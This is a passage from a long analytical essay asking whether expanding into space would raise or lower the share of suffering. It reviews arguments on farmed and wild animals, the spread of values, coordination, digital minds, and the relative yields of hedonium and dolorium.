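If animals do not count, the share of suffering has fallen by two thirds since the 1960s. It has also fallen if each animal counts for a hundredth of a human. Excluding fish, the share rises instead once an animal counts for about 12 percent as much as a human. Including fish lowers that threshold to about 2 percent, so someone who counts a chicken or a trout as a twentieth of a human would conclude that the share has risen, despite the improvements in human lives.

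The result depends on how bad the animals' lives are. Brauner and Grosse-Holz write that 93 percent of farmed animals live on factory farms and that the average life there is probably worse than no life. But the book *Compassion by the Pound*, which they cite, rates only the lives of pigs and caged laying hens as bad, and gives beef cattle, dairy cows, free-range hens and chickens raised for meat positive ratings. Other experts disagree about the meat chickens, which matters a great deal because they make up most of the farmed land animals. It is also uncertain whether insects, or even shrimp, can feel anything.

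The reversal could be temporary. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think animal farming will more likely than not shrink substantially or end, because moral concern may grow and substitutes may become cheaper than meat. But they add that world meat consumption per person has risen for more than fifty years, and that growing meat in a laboratory is technically hard.

### Wild animals

Wild animals outnumber humans and farmed animals by so much that they alone could determine whether past growth raised or lowered the share of suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use Tomasik's estimates of about ten thousand vertebrates, and between a hundred million and ten billion insects and spiders, for every human.

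The argument that wild animals' lives are mostly bad starts from how they reproduce. A cod can lay millions of eggs. If the population stays stable, an average of two young per pair survive to breed, and the rest starve, die of disease or are eaten. Most small animals have many young and lose nearly all of them. If each of these short lives contains more suffering than enjoyment, so does nature as a whole.

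The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave this argument a mathematical form in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995). He assumed that animals evolved enjoyment as a reward for success and suffering as a penalty for failure, and that producing either feeling uses some of the body's resources. Natural selection would then create the incentive an animal needs using as few resources as possible. Ng concluded that total suffering would probably exceed total enjoyment, because failures far outnumber successes.

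In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019), Zach Groff and Ng himself reported an error in this model. The corrected model no longer gave a definite answer. When failure is common, making every failure hurt badly takes a lot of resources. It can take fewer to make failure mildly unpleasant and the rare success very pleasant.

In a simplified version, 999 of every 1,000 young fail, and the motivation to succeed depends only on the gap between how good success feels and how bad failure feels. The balance of enjoyment and suffering in the arrangement that uses the fewest resources then depends heavily on how fast a feeling's use of resources rises with its intensity. If doubling the intensity takes four times the resources, success feels 999 times as good as failure feels bad, and total enjoyment equals total suffering. If doubling it takes eight times the resources,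 total suffering is about 32 times total enjoyment. If doubling it takes only about 2.8 times the resources, total enjoyment is 999 times total suffering. Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth for any animal.

A high death rate among the young does not prove that suffering predominates. In their illustration, Groff and Ng found that a higher failure rate could improve or worsen average welfare, depending on the species. They recommended a somewhat less pessimistic view of nature, though they found that suffering may weigh more heavily in animals with more intense experiences.

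Heather Browning and Walter Veit went further in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023), arguing that many wild animals may have good lives. An animal that dies very young may not yet be able to feel much, and a painful death may be short compared with the life before it. But they write that both sides are relying mostly on intuition until biologists develop methods for measuring welfare in the wild. Brauner and Grosse-Holz still think wild animals' lives would be negative in total under most views on which welfare matters, especially those on which small animals count for a lot.

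Human growth has reduced many wild populations. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) that the total mass of wild land mammals is about a seventh of what it was before humans affected it, and that livestock now outweigh wild mammals by more than ten to one. Insects are far more numerous, and their trend is less consistent. Roel van Klink and colleagues found in 2020 that land insects at the sites they studied were declining by about 9 percent a decade, while freshwater insects were increasing by about 11 percent.

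Fewer wild animals means less total wild-animal suffering, provided that the remaining animals fare no worse. The effect on the overall share of suffering depends on whether suffering makes up more or less of wild animals' experience than of everyone else's. Suppose wild animals have 900 units of experience, of which 60 percent is suffering, and humans have 100 units, of which 20 percent is suffering. The overall share is 56 percent. If the wild population halves, total suffering drops from 560 units to 290, but the share drops only to about 53 percent. If just 10 percent of wild animals' experience were suffering, halving their population would still cut total suffering from 110 units to 65, but it would raise the share from 11 percent to about 12 percent, because the animals lost had a lower share of suffering than humans.

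Past growth may have removed a great deal of suffering through habitat loss, which reduces the number of wild animals without requiring anyone to be kind. This gives only limited support to optimism about expansion, because habitat loss can only remove wild animals that already exist, and settlers might take wildlife to other planets.

### Projecting the present onto other planets

Copying today's mix of humans, farmed animals and wild animals onto other planets would not change the share of suffering. An extrapolation that predicts a different share has to assume that the mix changes or that some of these beings become better or worse off.

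Brauner and Grosse-Holz make both kinds of assumption in their model. They expect fewer animals per human than today, and give some probability to future people improving the lives of wild animals. The result is positive if each being is weighted by its number of neurons and negative if it is weighted by the square root of that number. A positive result means that weighted happiness is greater than weighted suffering, so the share of suffering is below one half, but it may not have fallen from its present level.

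Switching to the square root greatly increases the relative weight of very small brains. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a fruit fly's has roughly 100,000. The human counts for 860,000 times as much as the fly by neuron count but only about 930 times as much by square root, so the switch raises the fly's relative weight more than 900-fold.

In a future with 100,000 insects for every human, the insects' combined weight would be about an eighth of the humans' if each individual is weighted by neuron count, and more than a hundred times the humans' if each is weighted by the square root of neuron count. If the humans are happy, and the insects suffer on balance with a similar strength per unit of weight, total welfare would be positive under the first weighting and negative under the second. Both weightings would give a positive total with fewer than about 930 insects per human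 and a negative total with more than 860,000.

At the present ratio of at least a hundred million insects per human, even weighting by neuron count would give a negative total under these assumptions. The total would be positive only if insects became much scarcer relative to humans, or if their lives were much closer to neutral than human lives are. Brauner and Grosse-Holz had little confidence in their inputs for both the future ratio and the average welfare of insects. Neuron count may also be the wrong measure of how much an animal can feel, and there is no biological reason to prefer it to its square root.

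### How far the record carries over

Anthis sets out the best case for relying on past progress, which is that nobody fully understands why human life improved, so the long trend may be a better guide than any theory about what future people will do. His main objection is that this progress mostly benefited a narrow range of beings, whereas the future could contain many others. Past improvement could be followed by further improvement, stagnation or decline, especially for beings unlike those who benefited.

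The objection is strong because whatever improved human lives either did not reach the farmed animals outside that range or worked against them. The number of these animals grew much faster than the number of people, and the same technical progress that made people richer also produced factory farming.

Self-interest may have driven some of this progress. People can go on strike, vote, move away or rebel, and a healthy, educated worker is more useful to an employer than a sick one. Anthis notes that societies have often had reasons other than morality to treat people better, such as enlarging the workforce by extending rights. To the extent that such reasons explain past progress, we should expect it to continue for beings with some bargaining power, but not for chickens, which have no way to object and are no less profitable as a result.

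But moral concern has also widened. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point to the abolition of slavery, the rise of human rights and the decline of discrimination as signs that people now care about more of those around them, though they acknowledge that most of the evidence is anecdotal. They also report that most people worldwide express concern for farm animals, but that indirect questioning suggests the real concern may be much lower. Over the past sixty years, concern for animals has grown, but the number of animals on factory farms has grown faster. Concern could still catch up, as it did in some countries long after slavery had become profitable, but it has not yet done so for most farmed animals.

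Brauner and Grosse-Holz also note that they are extrapolating from about two hundred years of industrial history to perhaps 500 million years on Earth, and much longer elsewhere. Someone in 1700 who extrapolated from all earlier history would have predicted that half of all children would always die in childhood. Extrapolating from the past two hundred years could be too optimistic, since this period of improvement may turn out to be short and unusual.

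The trend could break altogether if value lock-in occurred, meaning that one set of values became dominant and later generations could no longer change it. Anthis mentions this risk and gives advanced artificial intelligence, much longer human lifespans and very fast space colonization as possible causes. Lock-in would stop the slow correction of moral mistakes that helped people in the past. If it happened while most people accepted factory farming, or similar treatment of other minds, that treatment could continue indefinitely. If it happened after concern had spread to everyone who can suffer, it would prevent a relapse.

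Digital minds would matter even more if they came to outnumber everyone else. Brauner and Grosse-Holz leave them out of their extrapolation and admit that this may be too simple. Anthis describes two kinds of society that could result. In one, most minds that can feel also have the power to leave a bad situation, perhaps because builders have no reason to make the machines that do unpleasant work able to feel. The history of human welfare would be a fairly good guide to that society. In the other, most of them are small, strange minds under someone else's control, and the history of farmed animals would be the closer comparison. We can't infer from past trends which is more likely, because nobody has yet had to decide how to treat a large population of designed minds.

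## Whether future agents would want less suffering and get it

Optimists also have an argument that does not depend on past trends. It starts from what people want:

1. Those who shape the future will have far more power over the world than anyone has today.
2. Hardly any of them will want suffering for its own sake, and many will prefer that others not suffer.
3. As their power grows, suffering will therefore become rarer.

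The conclusion does not quite follow, because people can dislike suffering and still refuse to give up anything to prevent it. The argument works only if people also care enough to make the sacrifices that prevention requires. "Rarer" is ambiguous too, because the share of suffering could fall while the total rose.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept the premise about power but think technology has made both kindness and harm easier. Someone who finds an injured stranger can now call an ambulance instead of carrying the stranger home and nursing them. Factory farming, meanwhile, hurts billions of animals, although the people who developed it only wanted to produce meat.

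Brauner and Grosse-Holz support the premise about wants by observing that most people would prefer everyone to be happy, other things being equal, that few have a comparable wish for everyone to suffer, and that societies outlaw hurting people but not helping them. They admit that the balance is hard to quantify. They also attribute most of the suffering that humans cause today to indifference or laziness rather than malice. This supports the premise but weakens the argument, because a world with little malice can still contain a great deal of suffering.

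### Parallel, orthogonal and anti-parallel preferences

A soldier who wants his enemies dead so that his side can take their land has what Brauner and Grosse-Holz call a self-regarding preference. If he hates them enough to want them to suffer even when he gains nothing, his preference is other-regarding. Beings without power depend mostly on people's other-regarding preferences, since nobody needs to bargain with them.

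Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare the other-regarding preferences of future agents with those we would have after long, well-informed reflection. The preferences are parallel if future agents want what we would want, and anti-parallel if they value exactly what we would consider harmful. They are orthogonal if future agents care about things we would be indifferent to and are indifferent to what we would care about. The standard example of an orthogonal agent is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary artificial intelligence that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible and is indifferent to human happiness.

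Future agents who care about moral reflection should be better at it than we are, because they will probably be more intelligent, know more and have more time. They might even have machines that let one being feel what another feels. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect reflection to make future preferences more parallel to ours. If preferences instead drift at random, they expect the result to be orthogonal to ours, because there are so many possible things to want that agents would be unlikely to end up wanting the exact opposite of what we do.

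Preferences can be pictured as directions in a space. Two random directions on a sheet of paper often point roughly against each other, but in a space with thousands of dimensions they are almost always close to a right angle. This makes close agreement as unlikely as close opposition. The vast number of possible preferences is therefore a reason not to expect cruelty, but it is no reason to expect kindness, which would have to come from reflection or from values that future agents inherit from us.

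Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that orthogonal preferences can do enormous harm as a side effect. A slave owner may gain some wealth while the slave loses far more, and a war over resources usually hurts the losers more than it benefits the winners. They acknowledge that some of the most discussed s-risks are side effects of this kind. Future agents might create sentient tools, which are minds that can feel, are made or kept for a task, and have no power over their own treatment. These tools could far outnumber the agents.

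People can disagree about a decision even when none of them wants anything bad. Conservationists and people who want to relieve wild animal suffering may disagree about whether to save a forest, even though conservationists don't want animals to suffer and the other group has nothing against ecosystems as such. Brauner and Grosse-Holz see more room for compromise here than between directly opposed preferences, since both sides might accept an ecosystem in which animals suffered less.

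The intentions argument is therefore good evidence against a future that people deliberately fill with suffering, but much weaker evidence about suffering that arises as a by-product. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think even a little concern for sentient tools could greatly reduce their suffering, because future agents could probably avoid most of it and keep most of the tools' productivity. If so, weak concern might keep the share of suffering low, but the total might still be high because the tools that still suffered could be extremely numerous.

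In a 2021 reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, DiGiovanni doubts that even parallel preferences would make the future good. He finds it plausible that future people will understand ethics better than we do, but thinks it is a much stronger claim that they will therefore create a good future. One of his reasons is a selection effect. A culture that thought life was not worth the suffering in it would leave few descendants, so a civilization that survives and spreads will probably favour creating more life, even when some of that life is miserable. This bears mainly on total suffering rather than its share, because people who prize life for its own sake would create happy beings as well as unhappy ones.

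DiGiovanni also argues that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the suffering humans cause would have failed to foresee the growth of factory farming. Digital minds might fare worse than animals, because people would find it even harder to sympathize with them.

DiGiovanni also disputes the guess that future agents will spend forty times as much on altruistic aims as on cruel ones. He would put the ratio at ten to one at most. Spending on cruelty would then be about 10 percent of altruistic resources, while expected spending on relieving suffering would stay near 5 percent. Expansion would therefore create about twice as much suffering as it relieved, reversing Brauner and Grosse-Holz's result. Spending on cruelty and on relief would be equal at a ratio of about twenty to one, and nobody has data that could distinguish a ratio of ten from one of forty.

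### Why patient people might inherit the future

Christiano argues in *Why might the future be good?* that natural selection does not favor selfishness, contrary to the common fear that competition will strip away empathy until only selfish agents remain. If one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself, both have reason to survive, gather resources and stop the other from taking everything. They behave differently only when they use the resources they have gathered.

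Christiano thinks selection favours patience instead. Suppose everyone earns a 5 percent return on their wealth each year. Patient investors reinvest all of it, while impatient ones spend part of it, so their wealth grows by only 2 percent. If patient investors start with 1 percent of all wealth, they will have about 77 percent of it after two hundred years. Christiano expects something similar in politics, where people who care about the next century can build up influence instead of using it on today's disputes. He expects the same in family size, if people have more children to shape the future. He concludes that in a thousand years, the most influential values will be those of people who care today about what happens then.

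This has not happened yet, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals, including humans, seldom plan far ahead, so the creatures that spread were those with an immediate drive to eat and breed. People also cannot copy their values reliably. Children disagree with their parents, and a charitable foundation can grow only by hiring staff who bring their own values. His argument therefore depends on people finding a way to pass on their values intact, which he associates mainly with machine intelligence.

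Christiano then considers what patient people want. People seem to reason in a more public-spirited way about the distant future than about next week. They rarely want most of civilization's resources for themselves, and even those who favour their own nation usually want its members to flourish. He guesses that a future built on humanity's combined long-term wishes would be perhaps ten times worse than one built on his own, but probably not a thousand times worse. He notes that his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

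Finally, Christiano thinks altruists would create most of the value even if they controlled only 1 percent of resources, because they would aim directly at good lives. Self-interested people have little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to make sure those people can enjoy life. They might fill the universe with machines that feel nothing, or with minds that crave survival but experience no joy.

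A commenter on the essay pointed out that this assumes people will build systems with stable values before much more evolution takes place, and will give them the altruistic values people have now. Christiano replied that he thinks this is likely, with a probability between 50 and 90 percent. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that Tomasik accepts the logic of the argument but doubts that altruists with very long horizons would outcompete corporations and governments with medium-term goals. He would be surprised if humane values, which have only modest control over the world today, had much more in the far future.

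Even if every step of Christiano's argument is right, his conclusion is about how good the future is, not about the share of suffering in it. He says his values are roughly aggregative, so a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. Suppose altruists control 1 percent of resources and create 1,000 units of happiness. Everyone else, while pursuing other aims, creates 200 units of happiness and 400 of suffering. Happiness exceeds suffering by 800 units, and altruists are responsible for most of the value, but suffering still makes up 25 percent of all experience.

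His conclusion implies a low share of suffering only if the resources outside altruists' control produce little suffering compared with the happiness altruists create, or if altruists use some of their influence to prevent that suffering. Creating happiness, for example as hedonium, could lower the share without reducing the amount of suffering.

### A model of competing values

*Should we expect the future to be good*, written by Neil Crawford for the Center on Long-Term Risk, tests Christiano's argument with the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how the shares of competing types change in a population:

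dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population in group i, and fᵢ is how fast that group spreads, through children or converts. The average rate, weighted by each group's share, is f̄. A group's share grows if it spreads faster than average and shrinks if it spreads more slowly.

The simplest version has two groups. Altruists who care about the long term start at 1 percent of the population, everyone else cares mainly about the short term, and altruists spread 10 percent faster. According to the paper, altruists reach 5 percent within 7 time steps, but the equation gives 16.5 steps. The ratio of altruists to others has to grow about 5.2-fold, and it grows by a factor of e to the power of 0.1 per step. If the 10 percent instead compounds once per step, the rise takes 17.3 steps. After 7 steps, altruists make up about 2 percent. If each step is a decade, reaching 5 percent takes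 about 165 years instead of 70.

A second example in the paper, in which altruists spread 50 percent faster and reach 60 percent of the population within 10 steps, does agree with the equation. In both cases the altruists' share eventually approaches 100 percent, so the error affects only how quickly that happens.

The outcome changes when the model includes fanatics, who also care strongly about the future but have values far from Christiano's. Crawford's examples include Nazis, Maoists and religious fundamentalists. In his run of the model, altruists start at 1 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2 percent and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The table gives the shares calculated from the equation.

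| Time step | Altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5.4 | 11% | 11% | 77% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | under 1% |

Fanatics catch up with altruists around step 5.4, while both groups are still growing. Altruists peak just above 20 percent around step 8.4, when fanatics already make up half the population, and then decline. Viewed alone, the altruists' growth over the first eight steps would seem to support Christiano's view.

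Crawford admits that no fanatical movement is likely to keep such an advantage forever. Another of his runs starts with altruists at 5 percent and several fanatical groups at 9.5 percent each, which take turns spreading very fast while the others stagnate. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the altruists, but the altruists grow much faster on average than any single group, so they come to outnumber the fanatics. By the equation, altruists make up more than 90 percent of the population after each of ten such groups has had one turn. The result therefore depends on average growth over a very long time, which nobody knows how to estimate. Fanatical movements have spread quickly in periods of fear and upheaval, while the appeal of impartial altruism may depend on peace and prosperity.

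Influence also depends on more than numbers. Altruists may reason better and cooperate more readily, but fanatics may be more willing to seize power and silence opponents. Crawford adds that altruists could lose even to people who don't care about the distant future, because altruists who understand how uncertain they are will hesitate to act drastically. A politician who only wants to stay in office can reshape institutions for centuries without considering the long-term effects.

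The model tracks the spread of values, so how much suffering would follow a victory for fanatics depends on what they want. A fanatical sect that wanted galaxies full of contented worshippers might cause little suffering, while a movement that believed in punishing unbelievers forever would cause a great deal. The model is a reason to doubt that kind people will be in charge, but forecasting suffering also requires considering what the others would do.

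### Competition and coordination

Perhaps nobody will control how the future goes, a possibility Bostrom raised in 2004. As Brauner and Grosse-Holz summarize his argument, unchecked evolutionary pressure combined with new technology could produce a future with very little of what we would value on reflection. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls it an evolutionary future when competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. If this permanently destroys most of the future's potential value, he calls the result value erosion, a term he takes from the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe.

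His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably not have chosen to farm if they had foreseen the consequences. But farming fed more people per square mile, and the larger farming societies won the fights over land. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or started farming.

Something similar could happen in space, where settlers who use all their resources to reproduce and claim more territory might gradually displace those who don't. Digital minds could evolve even faster, because they could copy and modify themselves. Assadi suggests that competition might give them more joy in their work, or more fear of doing it badly. Either feeling can keep a worker going, and competition would favour whichever worked better. The outcome would greatly affect the share of suffering. Bostrom imagines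 an extreme case in which consciousness turns out to be useless in economic competition and digital minds lose it altogether. Such a civilization would contain no suffering or happiness, however large it grew.

Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be, so value erosion does not imply a higher share of suffering. It does remove the main reason to expect a lower share, because intentions would no longer determine the outcome. Unless the minds that win can't suffer, total suffering looks more likely to rise, since competition favors large populations.

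Carl Shulman has argued that settlers who want to create something valuable would be at only a slight disadvantage against settlers who just want to spread, because they could postpone their aims until they had finished expanding. This would work only if they kept their values through a very long competition and could then defend what they had settled.

Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that hardly anyone wants. Separate powers could make and enforce agreements among themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could safely ignore its competitors, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands could before farmers had ships that reached them. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

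P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who puts these probabilities at 70, 60 and 50 percent should give an evolutionary future at least a 21 percent chance. Even if each form of protection is 80 percent likely to appear when the others have failed, the minimum is still 0.8 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, since Assadi does not defend particular ones. He also sets aside the chance that humanity first dies out or loses control to artificial intelligence, and including it would lower the result.

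Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful about coordination. They argue that cooperation usually benefits everyone involved, and that a civilization that avoided extinction long enough to settle space must have been good at it. Assadi describes a small-scale success in Alanya, Turkey, where fishers prevented overfishing without any outside authority by drawing lots for fishing spots and moving along one spot each day. Countries also agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

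However, cooperation mainly protects those who take part in it. Farmers, shippers and supermarkets coordinate to supply cheap chicken, which leaves the chickens worse off. A world government would also bring dangers. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could last a very long time, because it would have no rivals to fall behind and its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with. Coordination lets people choose the future, but keeping the share of suffering low also requires them to choose well for beings who have no say.

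### Would people agree on good values?

If people do get to choose, much depends on whether they come to agree on what is good. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most people with power probably won't come to hold the right moral view and act on it, even in favourable conditions.

People with very different outlooks agree today that health and wealth are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. As people get richer, they will turn to what they want for its own sake, and their views may diverge. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to people walking in different directions from the same spot, who are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

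They also don't expect artificial intelligence to bring agreement just by giving good advice. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and people may use AI in the same way. Objective moral truths, if they exist, could seem so alien that people would ignore them. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions.

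Wealth could make people more altruistic, because a person's own needs are easier to satisfy than a wish to help everyone. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away only about 6 percent of what their fortunes might earn in a year. Some selfish wishes, such as owning galaxies as collector's items, also have no natural limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that patience ensures good values, because people can be sincere and extremely patient and still have terrible ones.

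However, a future can fall far short of the best possible one without containing much suffering. Suppose the best future would contain 100 units of happiness and no suffering, and another future is only a tenth as good. That second future could contain 10 units of happiness and no suffering, or 55 units of happiness and 45 of suffering, which would make suffering 45 percent of the total.

Removing suffering may require less moral agreement than reaching the best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine people with different moral views each listing improvements in order of priority. The lists might match near the top, with items like curing easily treatable diseases and ending extreme poverty, and diverge only further down. Most of those first items relieve suffering. A civilization could make all the improvements people agree on, and eliminate most human misery, while missing nearly everything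 that would have made the future as good as possible.

A serious gap in this hopeful reading is that the people who write the lists might leave out many of the beings who suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that digital minds might be no better able than chickens to campaign for themselves, since designers could make minds that never complain. They think even a world of purely self-interested people could become "staggeringly better than the world today," but such people might also create digital servants with bad lives if it suited them.

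Even if most people are indifferent to digital minds, a minority who care about them could protect them through trade, by offering the others something in return for better treatment, and the price might be low. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in such bargains than in everyone reaching the same moral view, though they worry that bargaining could also encourage threats. How much suffering trade would prevent depends mostly on the price. A small minority could afford to end suffering that serves almost no purpose, but might not be able to afford to end suffering that makes the minds' owners rich.

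DiGiovanni sees another difficulty for people who think a good life needs many ingredients, such as knowledge, friendship and freedom as well as pleasure. Pain is bad on its own, so a future without the right combination of ingredients could lack most of what they value and still contain a lot of pain. This makes the balance of good and bad worse on their view, but it does not raise the suffering share, because that measure counts simple pleasure as happiness too.

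### The chance to stop later

Someone who is unsure whether expansion would be good might want to leave the decision to wiser descendants. Those descendants could still decide not to settle space, whereas human extinction would rule out any later choice to expand. The benefit of keeping this choice open is called option value.

Leaving the choice about expansion to future agents helps only if they would decide better than we could. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that they would need good enough values, a good enough idea of what expansion would be like, and the willingness to put morality ahead of the profits from settling space. They would also need to enforce the decision, because a single group that left anyway could start expansion alone. If they fell short on any of these, having the choice would not help.

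Agents good enough to decide against expanding for moral reasons would probably have treated other beings fairly well if they had expanded. Indifferent or malicious agents would do the most harm by expanding, and they would not want to stop. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented numbers for the value of expansion in four equally likely cases.

| The moral view we would hold after reflection | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
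|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Creating happiness matters too | −5 | 100 |

The average is −3.75. Good agents who concluded that preventing suffering matters most would call off expansion, which would change −10 to 0 and raise the average to −1.25, so the option to stop is worth 2.5. If indifferent agents would also stop whenever expansion was bad, the average would be 25 and the option would be worth 28.75. Most of the potential benefit is lost because the indifferent agents, who most need to stop, won't. In a separate model in which the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the option value at only 0.07.

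The effect on the suffering share can be even smaller. Suppose good and indifferent agents are equally likely to be in control, and the share after expansion would be 2 percent under good agents and 40 percent under indifferent ones. The expected share is then 21 percent. If good agents instead stay on Earth and reduce their share to 1 percent, the expected share falls only to 20.5 percent. If both expansions would have been equally large, expected total suffering falls by less than 5 percent even when staying prevents nearly all the suffering from the good agents' expansion, because nearly all expected suffering comes from futures in which indifferent agents expand.

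## Whether deliberate happiness would outweigh by-product suffering

Christiano thinks altruists could create most of a future's value with only 1 percent of its resources. Whether the share of suffering would then be small depends on how much happiness they could create per unit of resources, compared with the suffering produced as a by-product by minds working for everyone else. If minds designed for happiness produced it efficiently enough, the share could fall to a few percent even if hardly anyone gave up anything to prevent suffering.

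### Minds that feel and minds that work

Shulman's 2012 post on Reflective Disequilibrium considers what a civilization might do with computronium, a nickname for the most efficient computing hardware that mature technology could produce. Hedonium would be computronium programmed only for pleasure, and dolorium would be computronium programmed only for pain. Shulman expects that if a civilization spent even a modest part of a galaxy's resources on either, the feelings of humans and animals would hardly count in the total, and computronium doing other jobs would count for far less too. He therefore approximates the net pleasure in a colonized galaxy as

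(expected hedonium × pleasure per joule) − (expected dolorium × pain per joule).

He assumes by default that a joule produces as much pleasure in hedonium as pain in dolorium. The result is then positive as long as people make more hedonium than dolorium, and he thinks "quite weak benevolence" would be enough for that. Even selfishness might be enough, if some pleasure-lovers turned themselves into hedonium or made copies of themselves that did.

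Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare minds made to be happy with sentient tools. The maker of a tool wants as much work as possible from each unit of resources and gives it whatever feelings go with that. Someone who wants happiness can choose the number of minds and their design to get more of it. They think this could make minds built for happiness orders of magnitude more efficient at producing feeling. A human body spends about 20 percent of its energy on the brain. If we guess that a tenth of that energy supports conscious experience, and that a hundredth of that tenth supports very intense experience, then 0.02 percent of the body's energy goes to peak experience. A mind that spent all its energy on peak experience would produce 5,000 times as much of it from the same energy.

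*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes other ways in which digital minds could get more well-being from resources than humans do. They could be cheap to run, easy to copy, and able to think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than people. But digital workers would have the same advantages, which would multiply their suffering as readily as other minds' happiness. The share of suffering falls only because of features specific to the happy minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that limit human pleasures and, more speculatively, could create more intense bliss than any human brain can reach.

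### The arithmetic of a little benevolence

Suppose a civilization uses 99 percent of its resources to run sentient tools, which produce one unit of experience per unit of resources, half of it suffering and half happiness. It devotes the other 1 percent to hedonium, which produces 1,000 units of happiness per unit of resources. For every 100 units of resources, the tools produce 49.5 units of suffering and 49.5 of happiness, and the hedonium adds 1,000 of happiness. The hedonium therefore lowers the share of suffering from 50 percent to 49.5/1,099, or about 4.5 percent.

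In general, let t, h and d be the fractions of resources that go to tools, hedonium and dolorium, and let k and m be the yields of hedonium and dolorium. The suffering share is then

(t/2 + md) / (t + kh + md).

The table adds some dolorium, using resources that would otherwise have run tools.

| Hedonium | Dolorium | Suffering per 100 units of resources | Suffering share |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 50 | 50% |
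| 1% | none | 49.5 | 4.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 59.5 | 5.4% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 549 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.01%, pain ten times cheaper than pleasure | 149.5 | 12.5% |

Hedonium cuts the share of suffering to less than a tenth of what it was, almost entirely through dilution. The amount of suffering falls by only 1 percent, because hedonium replaces a few of the tools, and the remaining tools are no better off.

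Eliminating most of the tools' suffering could produce the same 4.5 percent share without any hedonium. If the tools suffered 4.5 percent of the time instead of half the time, total suffering would fall from 50 units to 4.5.

The benefit of hedonium depends on its yield, which is a guess. If it produced only 100 units of happiness per unit of resources, devoting 1 percent of resources to it would bring the share of suffering down to 25 percent. If it produced 10, the share would still be 45 percent. At the original yield, the share would be only 9 percent even if the tools did nothing but suffer, though total suffering would double. Brauner and Grosse-Holz can therefore be moderately hopeful while admitting that they don't know how good or bad a tool's life would be by default.

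Adding dolorium equal to a hundredth of the hedonium raises both the share of suffering and the total amount by about a fifth. The share still reaches only 5.4 percent because it started so low.

A civilization that stayed on Earth could also build hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. If it divided its resources in the same proportions as an expanding civilization, it would have the same share of suffering. Expansion would lower that share in this way only if it increased the fraction of resources that went to hedonium. That could happen if people wanted Earth for themselves but let enthusiasts build hedonium around distant stars. The fraction could instead fall if settlers who cared only about spreading took most of the stars.

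### Whether pleasure is as cheap as pain

Many people find it obvious that the worst pain is worse than the best pleasure is good, so it seems odd to assume that both take equal resources to produce. Shulman accepts that pain may outweigh pleasure in this way for humans and explains it by evolution. A deadly injury destroys all of an animal's future chances to breed, while a single mating adds little to its reproductive success. Shulman and Bostrom compare the stakes per second. A few moments in a fire can kill, but starving takes weeks, so no single meal is nearly as urgent as getting out of the fire.

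Brauner and Grosse-Holz list further reasons, which they credit to Shulman. Animals escape from pain as fast as they can and prolong pleasure, so they have less time to learn from a painful event, and the pain has to be more intense. Pleasures also have to fade, because an animal that never tired of eating would neglect everything else. Pain needs less protection against misuse, because an animal can misuse pleasure just by continuing to eat, but to switch off pain it would have to find a pain-relieving plant and learn what it does.

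Someone building hedonium would not be trying to keep an animal alive and breeding, so these pressures would not apply. The builder would need a mind in which the feeling is conscious and connects to memory and decisions, and Shulman thinks these requirements are similar for pleasure and pain.

This is a good reason to distrust our own experience as a guide to what designers could achieve, but it does not show that the two yields are equal. In *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022), Magnus Vinding objects that Shulman assumes the symmetry without defending it. Shulman does mention agents' choices and the number of neurons involved, but Knutsson (2017) asks how data on the choices of existing creatures could support a claim about hardware that nobody has invented.

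Knutsson also doubts that the comparison has a clear meaning. He likens it to asking whether a joule can produce more fear or more pride. Nobody could answer without first deciding what counts as one unit of each, and he thinks the same is true of pleasure and pain. One proposal is to count the smallest differences a subject can notice. But this might seem to overstate the suffering of a machine that produced a huge number of barely noticeable steps in pain, because it would not be suffering especially badly. If no common unit exists, the 1,000 in the resource model has no definite meaning, and neither does any suffering share that takes intensity into account.

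Even if a unit of energy can produce as much pleasure as pain, hardware for pain might be easier to create, as Knutsson notes, and Shulman compares only the energy that finished hardware uses. Such a difference in difficulty would matter most early on, or to a small group with little money for research, which might manage to make dolorium before anyone knew how to make hedonium. Across a galaxy, designing the hardware once would take a tiny fraction of the resources needed to run it.

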